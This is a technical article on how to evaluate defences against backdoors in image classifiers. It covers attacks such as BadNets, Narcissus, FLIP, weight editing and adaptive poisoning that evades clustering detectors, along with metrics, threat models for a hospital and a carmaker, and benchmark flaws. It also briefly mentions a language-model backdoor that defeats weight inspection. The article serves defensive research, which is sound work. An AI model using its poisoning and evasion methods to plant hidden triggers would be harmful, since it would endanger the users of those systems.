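# Evaluating backdoor defences for large-scale and safety-critical vision models

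## Backdoors, defences and the measures used to test them

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A vision model takes an image and returns a label or a set of labelled boxes. If it has a backdoor, it usually gives any image containing the trigger a label chosen by the attacker, called the target class, and behaves normally on all other images. Backdoors are possible because a neural network learns its behaviour through training instead of following rules written by a person. This training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images, and people cannot tell from reading the finished weights what the network will do with a new image.

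The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first papers on the subject. It used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The researchers pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto some of the stop signs, changed the labels of those pictures to "speed limit", and trained an ordinary sign detector on the mixture. The detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck to it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

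An ordinary accuracy test would show only that difference of 0.7 points. Someone who buys or downloads a model checks it on held-out images, none of which carry the trigger, so the backdoor never acts during the check, however many images are used. A backdoored model can even score higher than a backdoor-free one. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, the backdoored detector scored 90.2% on unmarked signs, slightly above the backdoor-free detector. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US detector to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images, compared with 72.7% for its backdoor-free counterpart, but still fell to 61.6% on signs with the sticker. Testing with the right trigger would reveal the backdoor, but the attacker picks the trigger from a practically unlimited stock of patterns, objects and image changes, and keeps it secret.

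### How a backdoor gets in

The stop-sign attack used poisoned data. The relabelled pictures look like stop signs except for the yellow square, so the easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to treat the square as strong evidence for "speed limit". An attacker who poisons data only needs a way to get some images into the training set, not access to the model. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered.

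An attacker who runs the training or supplies the code for it can plant a backdoor even if the owner's dataset is clean. For example, the attacker can alter the loss function, which is the formula for the error that training reduces.

An attacker can also skip training and insert a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) first looked for neurons, the network's elementary units, that they could silence with almost no loss of accuracy. Around 100 sample images were enough for this search. Among these neurons, they chose the ones whose responses differed most between images with and without the trigger, and enlarged the incoming weights until the two sets of responses barely overlapped. They then strengthened the connections from those neurons to the target class. Across four small datasets, the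 trigger worked at least 96% of the time and accuracy fell by about 3%. Inspecting the training data can't reveal this attack, because it doesn't poison the data.

### Four attacks that recur in the literature

- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on an image and changes its label to the target class.
- Blended, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixes a faint pattern into the whole picture. If *x* is the image and *k* the pattern, the poisoned image is α*k* + (1 − α)*x*, and a small α makes the pattern hard to see. In a face-recognition test, 115 poisoned pictures among about 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 80%.
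- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, adds no pattern at all but bends the whole image slightly and smoothly. The attacker controls the training and includes images bent in other ways with their true labels, which teaches the model to react to one particular warp.
- Narcissus, from Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, leaves every label correct. The attacker uses a stand-in model to compute a faint pattern that pushes images strongly towards the target class, and adds it to a few training images that already belong to that class.

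BadNets, Blended and WaNet are dirty-label attacks in their usual form, so a person inspecting the training set could notice, for example, a stop sign with the wrong label. Narcissus is a clean-label attack, meaning that the poisoned images keep their original labels. Such attacks are much harder to make work. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. A BadNets patch succeeded 88.12% of the time when the labels were changed, but only 2.60% of the time when they were kept, because the network could already predict those labels from the image content. The computed Narcissus trigger succeeded 97.36% of the time.

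### What a defence delivers

Defences produce different kinds of output, and the kind of output determines how a defence can be tested. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of attack and defence code, sorts 32 defences by the stage at which they act, their input and their output. The table below groups defences by output.

| What the defender gets | How it works, with an example | What the defender needs |
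|---|---|---|
| A cleaned dataset | Activation clustering looks for poisoned images by the unusual responses they cause inside a network | The training data |
| A safely trained model | Anti-Backdoor Learning uses the training loss to pick out suspect images and suppresses the backdoor during training | The training data and control of training |
| A verdict on a model (a model detector) | Neural Cleanse searches for a possible trigger for each class and flags a model if one is abnormally small | The model and, usually, some clean images |
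| A repaired model | Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, then trains the model a little further | The model and some clean images |
| A filtered input | STRIP disturbs each incoming image and flags it if the prediction stays fixed | The model while in use |

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the methods act after training and 33% during it. Most of the methods were tested on small datasets.

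A buyer with a trained model can test it for a backdoor or repair it without testing first, but both options have drawbacks. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, TrojAI, points out that a detector can always miss a backdoor. Repair reduces the model's accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean, and it may only weaken a backdoor rather than remove it.

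### Measuring attacks and repairs

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class.

If a test set has 10,000 images and 1,000 of them belong to the target class, the tester adds the trigger only to the other 9,000. The tester excludes the 1,000 because the target class is already the right answer for them, so they can't be used to measure the backdoor's effect. If the model assigns 8,550 of the 9,000 triggered images to the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,550 / 9,000 = 95%.

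The same 9,000 triggered images can also be given to a clean model, trained in the same way but without the attack. Suppose it puts 90 of them, or 1%, in the target class. These are ordinary mistakes, or mistakes caused by the trigger covering part of the picture, so they set the baseline for judging a defence. A repair that lowers ASR from 95% to 1% has removed all of the backdoor's effect that ASR can measure. If the clean model had scored 40% instead, the original 95% would be much weaker evidence of a backdoor, and a repaired model at 40% would be no worse than the clean one.

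Some triggers often fool even a clean model. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses computed perturbations designed to push an image towards the target class. These triggers fooled a classifier trained on clean data 41% to 76% of the time, depending on the network that generated them, and the backdoored classifier 82% to 97% of the time. Poisoning therefore added about 34 points on average, much less than the backdoored classifier's rates alone suggest. Even a plain sticker can affect a clean model. In another of the traffic-sign experiments by Gu and colleagues, the yellow square cut the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored detector's accuracy fell to 1.3%.

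Published ASR figures use different denominators. For attacks of this kind, Zeng and colleagues count only images from outside the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that includes the whole test set. In the worked example, this would raise the clean model's ASR from 1% to as much as 10.9%, because up to 1,000 correct classifications of target-class images would count as successful attacks. A similar choice may explain the clean-model rates in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), which are about 10%, 1% and 0.5% on datasets of 10, 100 and 200 classes. The paper describes these rates as chance level, but target-class images alone would also produce them. Zeng and colleagues report 0.44% for a clean model on CIFAR-10, one of the same datasets. The distortion shrinks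 as the number of classes grows, from very large with two classes to negligible with 1,000.

ASR should also be reported with clean accuracy, since a defence that ruins the model will stop the attack too. In experiments on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that the defences that lowered Narcissus's ASR the most did so by cutting clean accuracy to single digits. Yet in their survey, about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences were reported with ASR, but only 48% and 39% with clean accuracy. Clean-label poisoning concentrates on one class, and average accuracy can hide the damage there, so Zeng and colleagues report clean accuracy for the target class separately.

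A model can have a low ASR and still misclassify triggered images. Accuracy on triggered inputs, which Wu and colleagues call robust accuracy, is the share of those inputs that receive their true label. Suppose a repair of the model in the example leaves 180 of the 9,000 images in the target class (2%) and 6,300 with their true label (70%). The remaining 2,520 are assigned to other wrong classes, which may be no improvement in a car or a clinic. ASR and robust accuracy can sum to at most 100%, and Wu and colleagues found that after defence the sum fell further below 100% on datasets with more classes. Ordinary error explains part of this shortfall, as their undefended, clean models were right only 58% of the time on the dataset with the most classes. It does not explain all of it, because the shortfall was also larger on a dataset with 43 classes of German traffic signs than on CIFAR-10,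 although clean models are more accurate on the signs.

All these figures cover only the trigger the tester knows. In the 2026 paper, Abad and colleagues repaired backdoored models until the original trigger worked only 7% to 10% of the time, then searched for other patterns that push the network's internal responses in the same direction. The new patterns succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. The search could change each pixel by up to an eighth of its range, and changes that large can fool many models that have no backdoor, so this result also needs to be compared with the same search on a clean model. Still, the backdoor may remain even when a low ASR after repair shows that the known trigger has stopped working.

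### Measuring detectors

A model detector gives each model a suspicion score and flags every model that scores above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. If a detector flags 80 of 100 backdoored models and 10 of 100 clean ones, the rates are 80% and 10%. The same two measures apply to input filters, with images in place of models.

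Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every threshold. The area under it, ROC-AUC, summarises the curve in one number, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (ties count half). As *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) explains, 0.5 means no separation and 1.0 means perfect separation. TrojAI used ROC-AUC to rank detectors on its public leaderboard.

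ROC-AUC is convenient for ranking detectors but gives little information about how a detector performs at the threshold a user picks. It also doesn't depend on how common backdoors are, which in use strongly affects how many alarms are correct. About half of the TrojAI models had a backdoor. If only 10 models in 1,000 had one, the detector above would flag 8 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 clean models, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

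False positives were a persistent problem in TrojAI. A network can look backdoored if poor training makes it often confuse two classes, or if it is easy to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs computed after training to cause mistakes. Reese and colleagues tried to make their test models accurate and reasonably resistant to such inputs, so that detectors would have to find the backdoor itself. Even so, many false alarms turned out to be ordinary misclassification, and the competing teams had to build extra filters to remove them.

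## Stating the threat and choosing the attacks

A drop in ASR from 95% to 1% is measured for a particular set of attacks, attacker capabilities and defender resources, and may not hold if any of these change. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) explains that finding backdoored examples is an ill-defined task without an assumption about the data or the attack, so every defence rests on one, stated or unstated. Neural Cleanse, for instance, relies on the trigger being small. An attacker who knows a defence's assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

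A testable claim therefore has to specify the attacker, what the attacker can alter, what the defender has access to and which outcome counts as failure. The usual labels are too coarse for this. Abad and colleagues describe a threat as white-box if attacker and defender both have full access to the model, the training process and the data, and as black-box if the defender can only send inputs and read outputs and the attacker can only act indirectly. Everything in between is grey-box, which includes both buyers described below, even though they can run very different defences.

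### A hospital that receives a finished model

Suppose a hospital buys a model that sorts chest X-rays into "normal" and several diseases. The attacker could be the vendor, an employee of the vendor or anyone who handled the file before delivery, and could have poisoned the data, changed the training code or edited the weights. The hospital holds the weights (if the contract provides them), some of its own scans with diagnoses that its doctors have checked, and modest computing power. It has no training data. The failure it fears most is a diseased scan that the model calls "normal" because of a trigger. With invented numbers, its claim about a repair method could read:

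> If someone planted a backdoor from our test panel before the model was delivered, then after we repair it with 2,000 of our own scans, the model classifies triggered scans of diseased patients as "normal" at most 2 percentage points more often than a clean model does. The repair lowers accuracy on clean scans by at most 1 percentage point.

The claim must be limited to a list of backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a paper on language models, summarises proofs that whoever constructs a network's weights can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them. One of the proofs extends to pretrained image models. Some rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard to compute. If those assumptions hold and the vendor is the attacker, no detector can rule out every backdoor in the hospital's model. The proofs don't cover an attacker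 who can only poison training data.

The claim also has to specify which trusted images the hospital will use. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested seven repair methods against seven attacks, each time with clean images equal to 5% of the training set. Images the model had seen in training preserved its accuracy best, but plain fine-tuning on them was poor at removing the Blended backdoor and worked better with unseen images. Synthetic images, images from another source and images with altered brightness all reduced accuracy, especially when the method fine-tuned the network instead of making limited changes to it.

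The hospital's scans come from its own machines, so they may resemble the brightness-altered images more than the vendor's training data. If so, a test that repairs models with leftover training images would overstate how well the repair would work for the hospital. Such a test could also use too many images. If the vendor trained on 200,000 scans, the usual 5% would be 10,000, five times what the claim above allows.

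### A carmaker that trains on a contractor's labels

Suppose a carmaker collects its own road images and pays a contractor to label them. An attacker at the contractor can change labels but not pixels, and has no access to training. The carmaker holds all the images, runs the training itself and has plenty of computing power, but it has no labels it knows are correct unless its own staff check some.

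An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the training labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies FLIP, an attack that chooses which labels to change so that a network trained on unaltered images still learns to respond to a trigger. When FLIP changed 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 (3%), the model classified 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen source class as the target class. A search for altered images would not detect this attack. FLIP also doesn't fit the usual categories of dirty-label and clean-label attacks, because both alter images.

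The carmaker can judge a label audit by how well it ranks the wrong labels, or by the model trained on what the audit keeps. The two can disagree. On two of four class pairs, a method named Confident Learning had a higher ROC-AUC than the audit that Dey and Islam favoured, yet on one pair, dogs relabelled as cats, it left 2.6 times the attack success. The cost in data also varies. On the truck-to-deer pair, an established defence, SPECTRE, cut ASR to about 1% by deleting 20% of every class. The favoured audit deleted 6%, with a lower ASR and higher clean accuracy, though on the three harder pairs it left about a quarter of the attack in place. The carmaker's claim should therefore concern the retrained model and include a limit on deletions:

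> If the contractor changed up to 3% of the labels and no images, the audit discards at most 10% of the data, and a model trained on the remaining data reads triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs at most 1 percentage point more often than a model trained on correct labels.

The table shows which kinds of defence each buyer can run.

| Defence | Hospital | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset cleaning | No, the vendor keeps the data | Yes, if the method needs no trusted labels |
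| Safe training | No | Yes |
| Model detector | Yes, if it has the weights; some detectors also need a pool of example models | Yes |
| Model repair | Yes, if it has the weights and suitable trusted scans | Yes, once staff have checked some labels |
| Input filter | Yes; a filter such as STRIP needs only the model's outputs | Yes, if it is fast enough for a moving car |

Neither buyer can measure ASR on the suspect model, because nobody knows whether it has a trigger or what that trigger is. The tester instead has to train stand-in models, plant known backdoors in some of them and run the defence on these models. The usefulness of the result depends on how well the planted backdoors represent the threat in the claim.

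### Choosing attacks by their properties

A small set of attacks that differ in the properties defences rely on covers more than a larger set of similar attacks. For example, ten attacks that all stamp a patch on an image and change its label test much the same thing.

Whether an attack keeps labels correct is one such property. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, three model detectors detected working BadNets backdoors across several network types but missed working Narcissus backdoors, which keep every label correct.

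Attacks also differ in whether the trigger is the same for every image. Trigger inversion searches for a single reusable pattern. Abbasi and colleagues point to the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, which has no such pattern because a second network generates a different trigger for each image.

The number of target classes also matters. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, used one trigger whose effect depends on the true class of the image, so a triggered cat might be classified as a truck and a triggered ship as a bird. They tested six defences on CIFAR-10. All six cut the ASR of the ordinary single-target attack from 97.4% to below 12.1%, but with two to ten targets, ASR stayed above 70% in half of the settings. One defence, the Victim and the Beneficiary, left an ASR of 0.7% with one target, 58.9% with five and 85.4%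 with ten.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to assumptions that no longer hold. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, relies on a network learning the backdoor faster than its real task. That is reasonable if the network only has to spot a patch, but here it must also recognise what is in the picture. Using several targets does not have this effect by itself. When each target had its own trigger, the attack was effectively several single-target attacks, and a defence that had failed against most of the shared-trigger versions kept ASR below 40% throughout.

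Finally, attacks leave traces in different places. According to Abad and colleagues, WaNet is hard to see in the pixels but easy to find in the network's internal features. The reverse is true of Adaptive-Blend, an attack covered in the next part. A third attack, Grond, is hard to find in pixels, features or weights. Hong and colleagues edit only the weights. Only 9 of the 183 papers in the survey reported how well their attacks were hidden.

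The threat in the claim then decides which attacks are relevant:

| Attack | What it adds to a panel | Hospital | Carmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A simple reference point: fixed patch, changed labels | Yes | Only if outsiders can alter images |
| Narcissus | Correct labels | Yes | Only if outsiders can alter images |
| Input-Aware Dynamic | A different trigger for each image | Yes | Only if outsiders can alter images |
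| One trigger, many targets | Errors spread over several classes | Yes | Only if outsiders can alter images |
| Adaptive-Blend | Weak traces in internal features | Yes | Only if outsiders can alter images |
| FLIP | Changed labels on untouched images | Yes, though a vendor has easier options | Yes |
| Edited weights | Clean training data | Yes | No, the carmaker trains the model |

Only FLIP fits the carmaker's claim as written, so the carmaker's panel should vary FLIP's class pairs, triggers and number of changed labels. If the company also buys images or collects them from the web, it needs a second claim and most of the attacks in the other rows.

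### The adaptive attacker: how feature clustering failed

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to survive it. The best-known example in vision targets activation clustering and similar defences. Just before its final decision, a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called the image's latent representation. Researchers had noticed that, within the target class, the representations of poisoned and clean images formed two separate clusters, and these defences assume this separation. They train a model on the suspect data, examine the representations one class at a time, delete any odd cluster and train again.

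Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, asked whether an attacker who can only poison data could prevent the clusters from forming. They reasoned that the clusters appear because the network learns the trigger as a very strong signal that overrides the rest of the image. Their attack therefore leaves the correct labels on some of the images that carry the trigger. The network can then no longer fit the data using the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with the image's ordinary content, which moves the representations of poisoned images closer to those of clean ones. This also weakens the backdoor, so the attacker puts partial, fainter triggers in the training data and uses the full trigger once the model is trained.

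Qi and colleagues tested two versions on CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled images. The table compares how these versions and their ordinary counterparts performed against SPECTRE, the strongest of the four clustering defences in the study.

| Attack | ASR without defence | Mislabelled images removed | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
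| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE failed here even though the experimenters chose how many images it would delete based on the true number of mislabelled images, which a real defender wouldn't know.

The adaptive attacks also alter 150 or 300 correctly labelled images, so their full poisoning rates are 0.6% and 0.9%, against 0.3% for the ordinary attacks. To make the comparison fairer, Qi and colleagues reran the ordinary attacks with 300 poisoned images, and SPECTRE still removed nearly all of them. They also used the Adaptive-Patch triggers without the correctly labelled images, and SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poisoned images. These controls support the explanation that the correct labels, more than the choice of trigger or the amount of poison, defeated the defence.

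The attack became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images. It was also aimed at one family of defences, and others did better against it. Neural Attention Distillation, a repair method, reduced the success rate of Adaptive-Blend to 9.5% and Adaptive-Patch to 19.5%, although clean accuracy dropped from about 92% to 81%. A tester can't tell whether the adaptation caused a defence to fail without also testing the ordinary version of the attack. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, two of the clustering defences removed no poisoned images even from the ordinary attacks, so their failure against the adaptive versions isn't evidence that the adaptation worked. SPECTRE's failure on the same images is better evidence, because it removed all of the ordinary poison but none of the adaptive poison.

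Researchers responded in two ways. One was to build defences that examine more of the network. TED-LaST (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an input filter, follows an image through every layer and checks how close it stays to clean images of the class the model predicts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of triggered images caught, was 93.7% on Adaptive-Blend and 92.9% on Adaptive-Patch, compared with 69.4% and 79.3% for its predecessor. Mo and colleagues then gave the attacks several targets. In the hardest combination, TED-LaST scored 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.2% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These attacks combine known poisoning tricks but don't optimise against TED-LaST's own detection score, which would be a harder test. The filter also used 200 clean images per class, more than a hospital may have for a rare disease, and its threshold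 allows false alarms on 5% of clean images.

The other response was to run the analysis on a network that the attacker hasn't influenced. In the FLIP experiments, Dey and Islam checked whether each image's label agreed with those of its nearest neighbours. The check had a ROC-AUC of 0.546 on the dog-to-cat pair when it used the poisoned model's features, barely better than chance. It reached 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder that wasn't trained on the labels.

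Attacks with the same name can also differ between tests. Qi and colleagues found that STRIP detected 99.0% of Adaptive-Patch images with one full trigger, which had an attack success rate (ASR) of 97.5%, but only 5.3% with a weaker trigger, which had an ASR of 25.6%. Mo and colleagues report an F1 of 1.9% for STRIP against an attack of the same name. A detection rate for an adaptive attack therefore means little without the trigger and its ASR.

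### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent defences often come with an adaptive test by their own designers, but some of these tests are more informative than others. The test in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) is well designed. The defence compares the suspect model with CLIP, a public model trained on images and captions, and the test includes a separate attack on each model. The attacker knows the defence and can see the whole training set, but can only add poisoned samples, at a rate of 5%.

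*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) presents a training method that, like Anti-Backdoor Learning, relies on networks learning poisoned images sooner than clean ones. The adaptive attacker tries to slow the learning of poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 99.99% without the defence and 0% with it, while clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49%. The 99.99% ASR shows that the backdoor worked, but not that the network learned it slowly. If the network still learned it quickly, the attack didn't test the defence's assumption. Learning curves for the poisoned and clean images would show whether the attack slowed the learning.

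*DEFUSE* (2026), a filter for image encoders, rebuilds each image from the encoder's features and treats a poor match as a sign of a trigger. An attacker who added a computed perturbation to improve the match lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images brought it back to 0.90. The 0.90 was measured against an attacker who didn't know about the noise, so a full test would let the attacker adapt to it.

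Dey and Islam gave their attacker the defender's encoder and scoring code, and the audit that had performed best against the fixed attack was the first to fail. They treat this result as a lower bound, because the attacker could choose which labels to change but not what to change them to. Khilar went further with a method that had recovered part of the trigger from a language model's weights for all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker added the method's own statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method recovered nothing, and the backdoor still worked every time. A buyer learns more from a reported failure like this than from a list of attacks that the defence survived, because the failure shows what an attacker would need to know and do.

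### Keeping the test valid

Before applying any defence, the tester must confirm that the backdoor works. Dey and Islam tried to reproduce a published version of FLIP with a small corner patch as the trigger. The published ASR was 99.9%, but theirs was 32.4%. Compared with the published figure, any defence tested on that model would have seemed to remove two thirds of the attack even if it did nothing. Attacks with many targets are also prone to low ASR. When Wang and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of CIFAR-10, the ordinary attack reached 87.8% and the ten-target version 43.8%. A tester can guard against this by fixing a minimum ASR in advance, well above the clean model's rate, and reporting weaker attacks separately.

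All defences need equal tuning effort. Most have settings, such as how many images to delete or how long to fine-tune, and researchers spend more time on the settings of their own method. Dey and Islam show how much this can matter. They first used SPECTRE to delete the 2,728 most suspicious images across the whole dataset, which removed 23.3% of the poison. But SPECTRE scores images relative to their own class, so scores from different classes aren't comparable. When they made the same number of deletions within the class that held almost all the poison, they removed 80.5%. They attributed the difference to how they had used the method and changed the procedure.

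Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings, and accept that this probably understated how well some of them work. They recommend that testers who tune the settings instead put the same effort into each defence. Each could get the same number of trial settings and the same computing time. The tuning should also use only information that the claim assumes the defender has. Choosing settings by the ASR of the real trigger, or by the true number of poisoned images, uses information that neither the hospital nor the carmaker has. One way to avoid this is to tune on a separate set of attacks, then fix the settings before running the panel.

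Finally, every defence should also be run on clean models and clean data, which are what most buyers will have. These runs provide the baseline for ASR and show how much harm the defence does when there is no attack. On a clean CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that Spectral Signatures, another clustering defence, discarded 15% of the training images, and SPECTRE discarded 1.5%. The harm can be far greater. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Abad and colleagues, with no poisoning, average clean accuracy was 82.4% under the mildest defence, 12.6% under another and 3.6% under the most destructive.

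## Choosing datasets and models: from small benchmarks to ImageNet

A defence's result on one dataset can be a poor guide to its result on another. Metasift, which tries to sift a clean subset out of a poisoned training set, left 12.6% clean accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues also ran it on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It kept about 71% accuracy there, roughly the same as undefended models, and blocked nearly all of the attacks that worked on those models. No other defence in the study did both, so a tester who used only CIFAR-100 would have rejected the one method that worked at the larger scale.

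### What researchers usually test on

The survey by Abad and colleagues covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

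The paper's introduction says that 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion says that 73% used only those datasets. The introduction is more likely to be right, because most of the papers used three datasets.

Most papers also tested only one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet, and only one to five attacks. The newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021.

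Shared benchmarks have the same gap. The first version of BackdoorBench (Wu and colleagues, 2022) covered eight attacks, nine defences and five networks. The 2024 version has code for 20 attacks and 32 defences, and reports results for 12 attacks against 16 defences. It adds a vision transformer but keeps the same four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. The largest, Tiny-ImageNet, has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes.

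### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K in more than 3,000 experiments. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121), which slide small filters across an image, and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

The attacks were BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor, whose trigger is a computed perturbation that works on many images. The poisoning rates were 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, plus 0% to show what each defence does without an attack.

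On MNIST, several defences worked well. One of them, PDB, has the defender plant a harmless backdoor that competes with the attacker's. PDB kept about 99% accuracy with an ASR below 10%. The table shows results for PDB and six other defences on the harder datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%, averaged over networks and attacks.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | CIFAR-100: ASR | ImageNet-1K: clean accuracy | ImageNet-1K: ASR |
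|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |
| PDB | 62.2% | 22.0% | No result | No result |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| BadExpert | 82.2% | 87.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Spectral Signatures | 55.0% | 79.6% | 15.5% | 97.7% |

Metasift's accuracy on ImageNet-1K ranged from about 66% to 80% depending on the network, with an attack success rate of 1% or less. The other defences failed. BadExpert kept the model accurate but left most of the attack in place, while I-BAU and Neural Attention Distillation made the model unusable. PDB and two other defences did not finish within ten hours. Some ImageNet-1K runs timed out even after 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

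The ASR of a destroyed model carries no information about the backdoor. An accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes is what a model would get by giving every image the same label. If that label is the target class, ASR is 100%, and otherwise it is 0%. This probably explains the ASR of 50.0% for Neural Attention Distillation, which was the same with no poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, its ASR was 42.9%, or three sevenths, which is what would result if three of seven ruined models gave every image the target label.

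Testers need both clean and poisoned data to evaluate a defence. Anti-Backdoor Learning, for example, kept 69.7% accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K, but its accuracy fell to 0.2% or less with any poisoning.

The evidence that Metasift works on ImageNet-1K comes from only three attacks, all dirty-label. Without a defence, BadNets reached an ASR of about 80%, Blended 85% to 91% and WaNet 48% to 68%. Narcissus and AdvDoor stayed below 2%, so they could not show whether a defence worked. Metasift also needs the training data, so the carmaker described earlier could use it but the hospital could not.

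The default settings probably understated how well some of the defences work, and they matter most here because researchers will often have chosen them on small datasets. The experiments show that published code, used as released, rarely works on ImageNet-1K, but some of the methods might work with better settings. Abad and colleagues don't establish why Metasift failed on CIFAR-100, and unsuitable settings could be the reason there too.

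Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defence. Accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half, so a small difference between two defences in a single run could easily be due to chance.

### Scores that reward a destroyed model

Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score to measure how well a defence carries over between datasets. For each experimental setting, they calculate the defence's mean ASR across datasets, then the average distance of each dataset's ASR from that mean. The score is the average of these results over all settings. A low score means ASR is similar on every dataset.

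Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 65% on ImageNet-1K. The mean is 30%, the distances from it are 25, 10 and 35 points, and the score is the average distance, about 23. The formula doesn't account for clean accuracy or for whether ASR is low. A defence that ruins every model, so that none ever predicts the target class, therefore gets a perfect score of 0, because ASR is 0% on all three datasets. A defence that does nothing also scores 0 if the attack succeeds 95% of the time on every dataset.

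The three defences in the study with scores closest to zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. On ImageNet-1K, Trap and Replace kept at most 15% accuracy, I-BAU kept about 2%, and PDB produced no results.

Including accuracy in a score doesn't always solve the problem. Wu and colleagues use the defence effectiveness rate, which is

(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

with any rise counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. Now suppose that an attack has an ASR of 95%, and a repair makes the model give every image the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from about 94% to 10%, and the repair scores about 0.56. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy falls from about 58% to 0.5%, and the score is about 0.69. The ruined model beats doing nothing on both datasets, and scores higher on the harder one because it had less accuracy to lose. Despite this advantage, most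 defences in BackdoorBench scored clearly lower on Tiny-ImageNet than on the three easier datasets.

A safer method is to set a minimum clean accuracy before the test. Any run that falls below it or doesn't finish counts as a failure, whatever its ASR.

### What the number of classes does to a poisoning rate

Attacks with the same poisoning rate can be very different, because each class makes up a smaller share of the data as the number of classes grows.

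| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images per class | One class as a share of the data | Images altered at a rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 250 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 250 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 500 |
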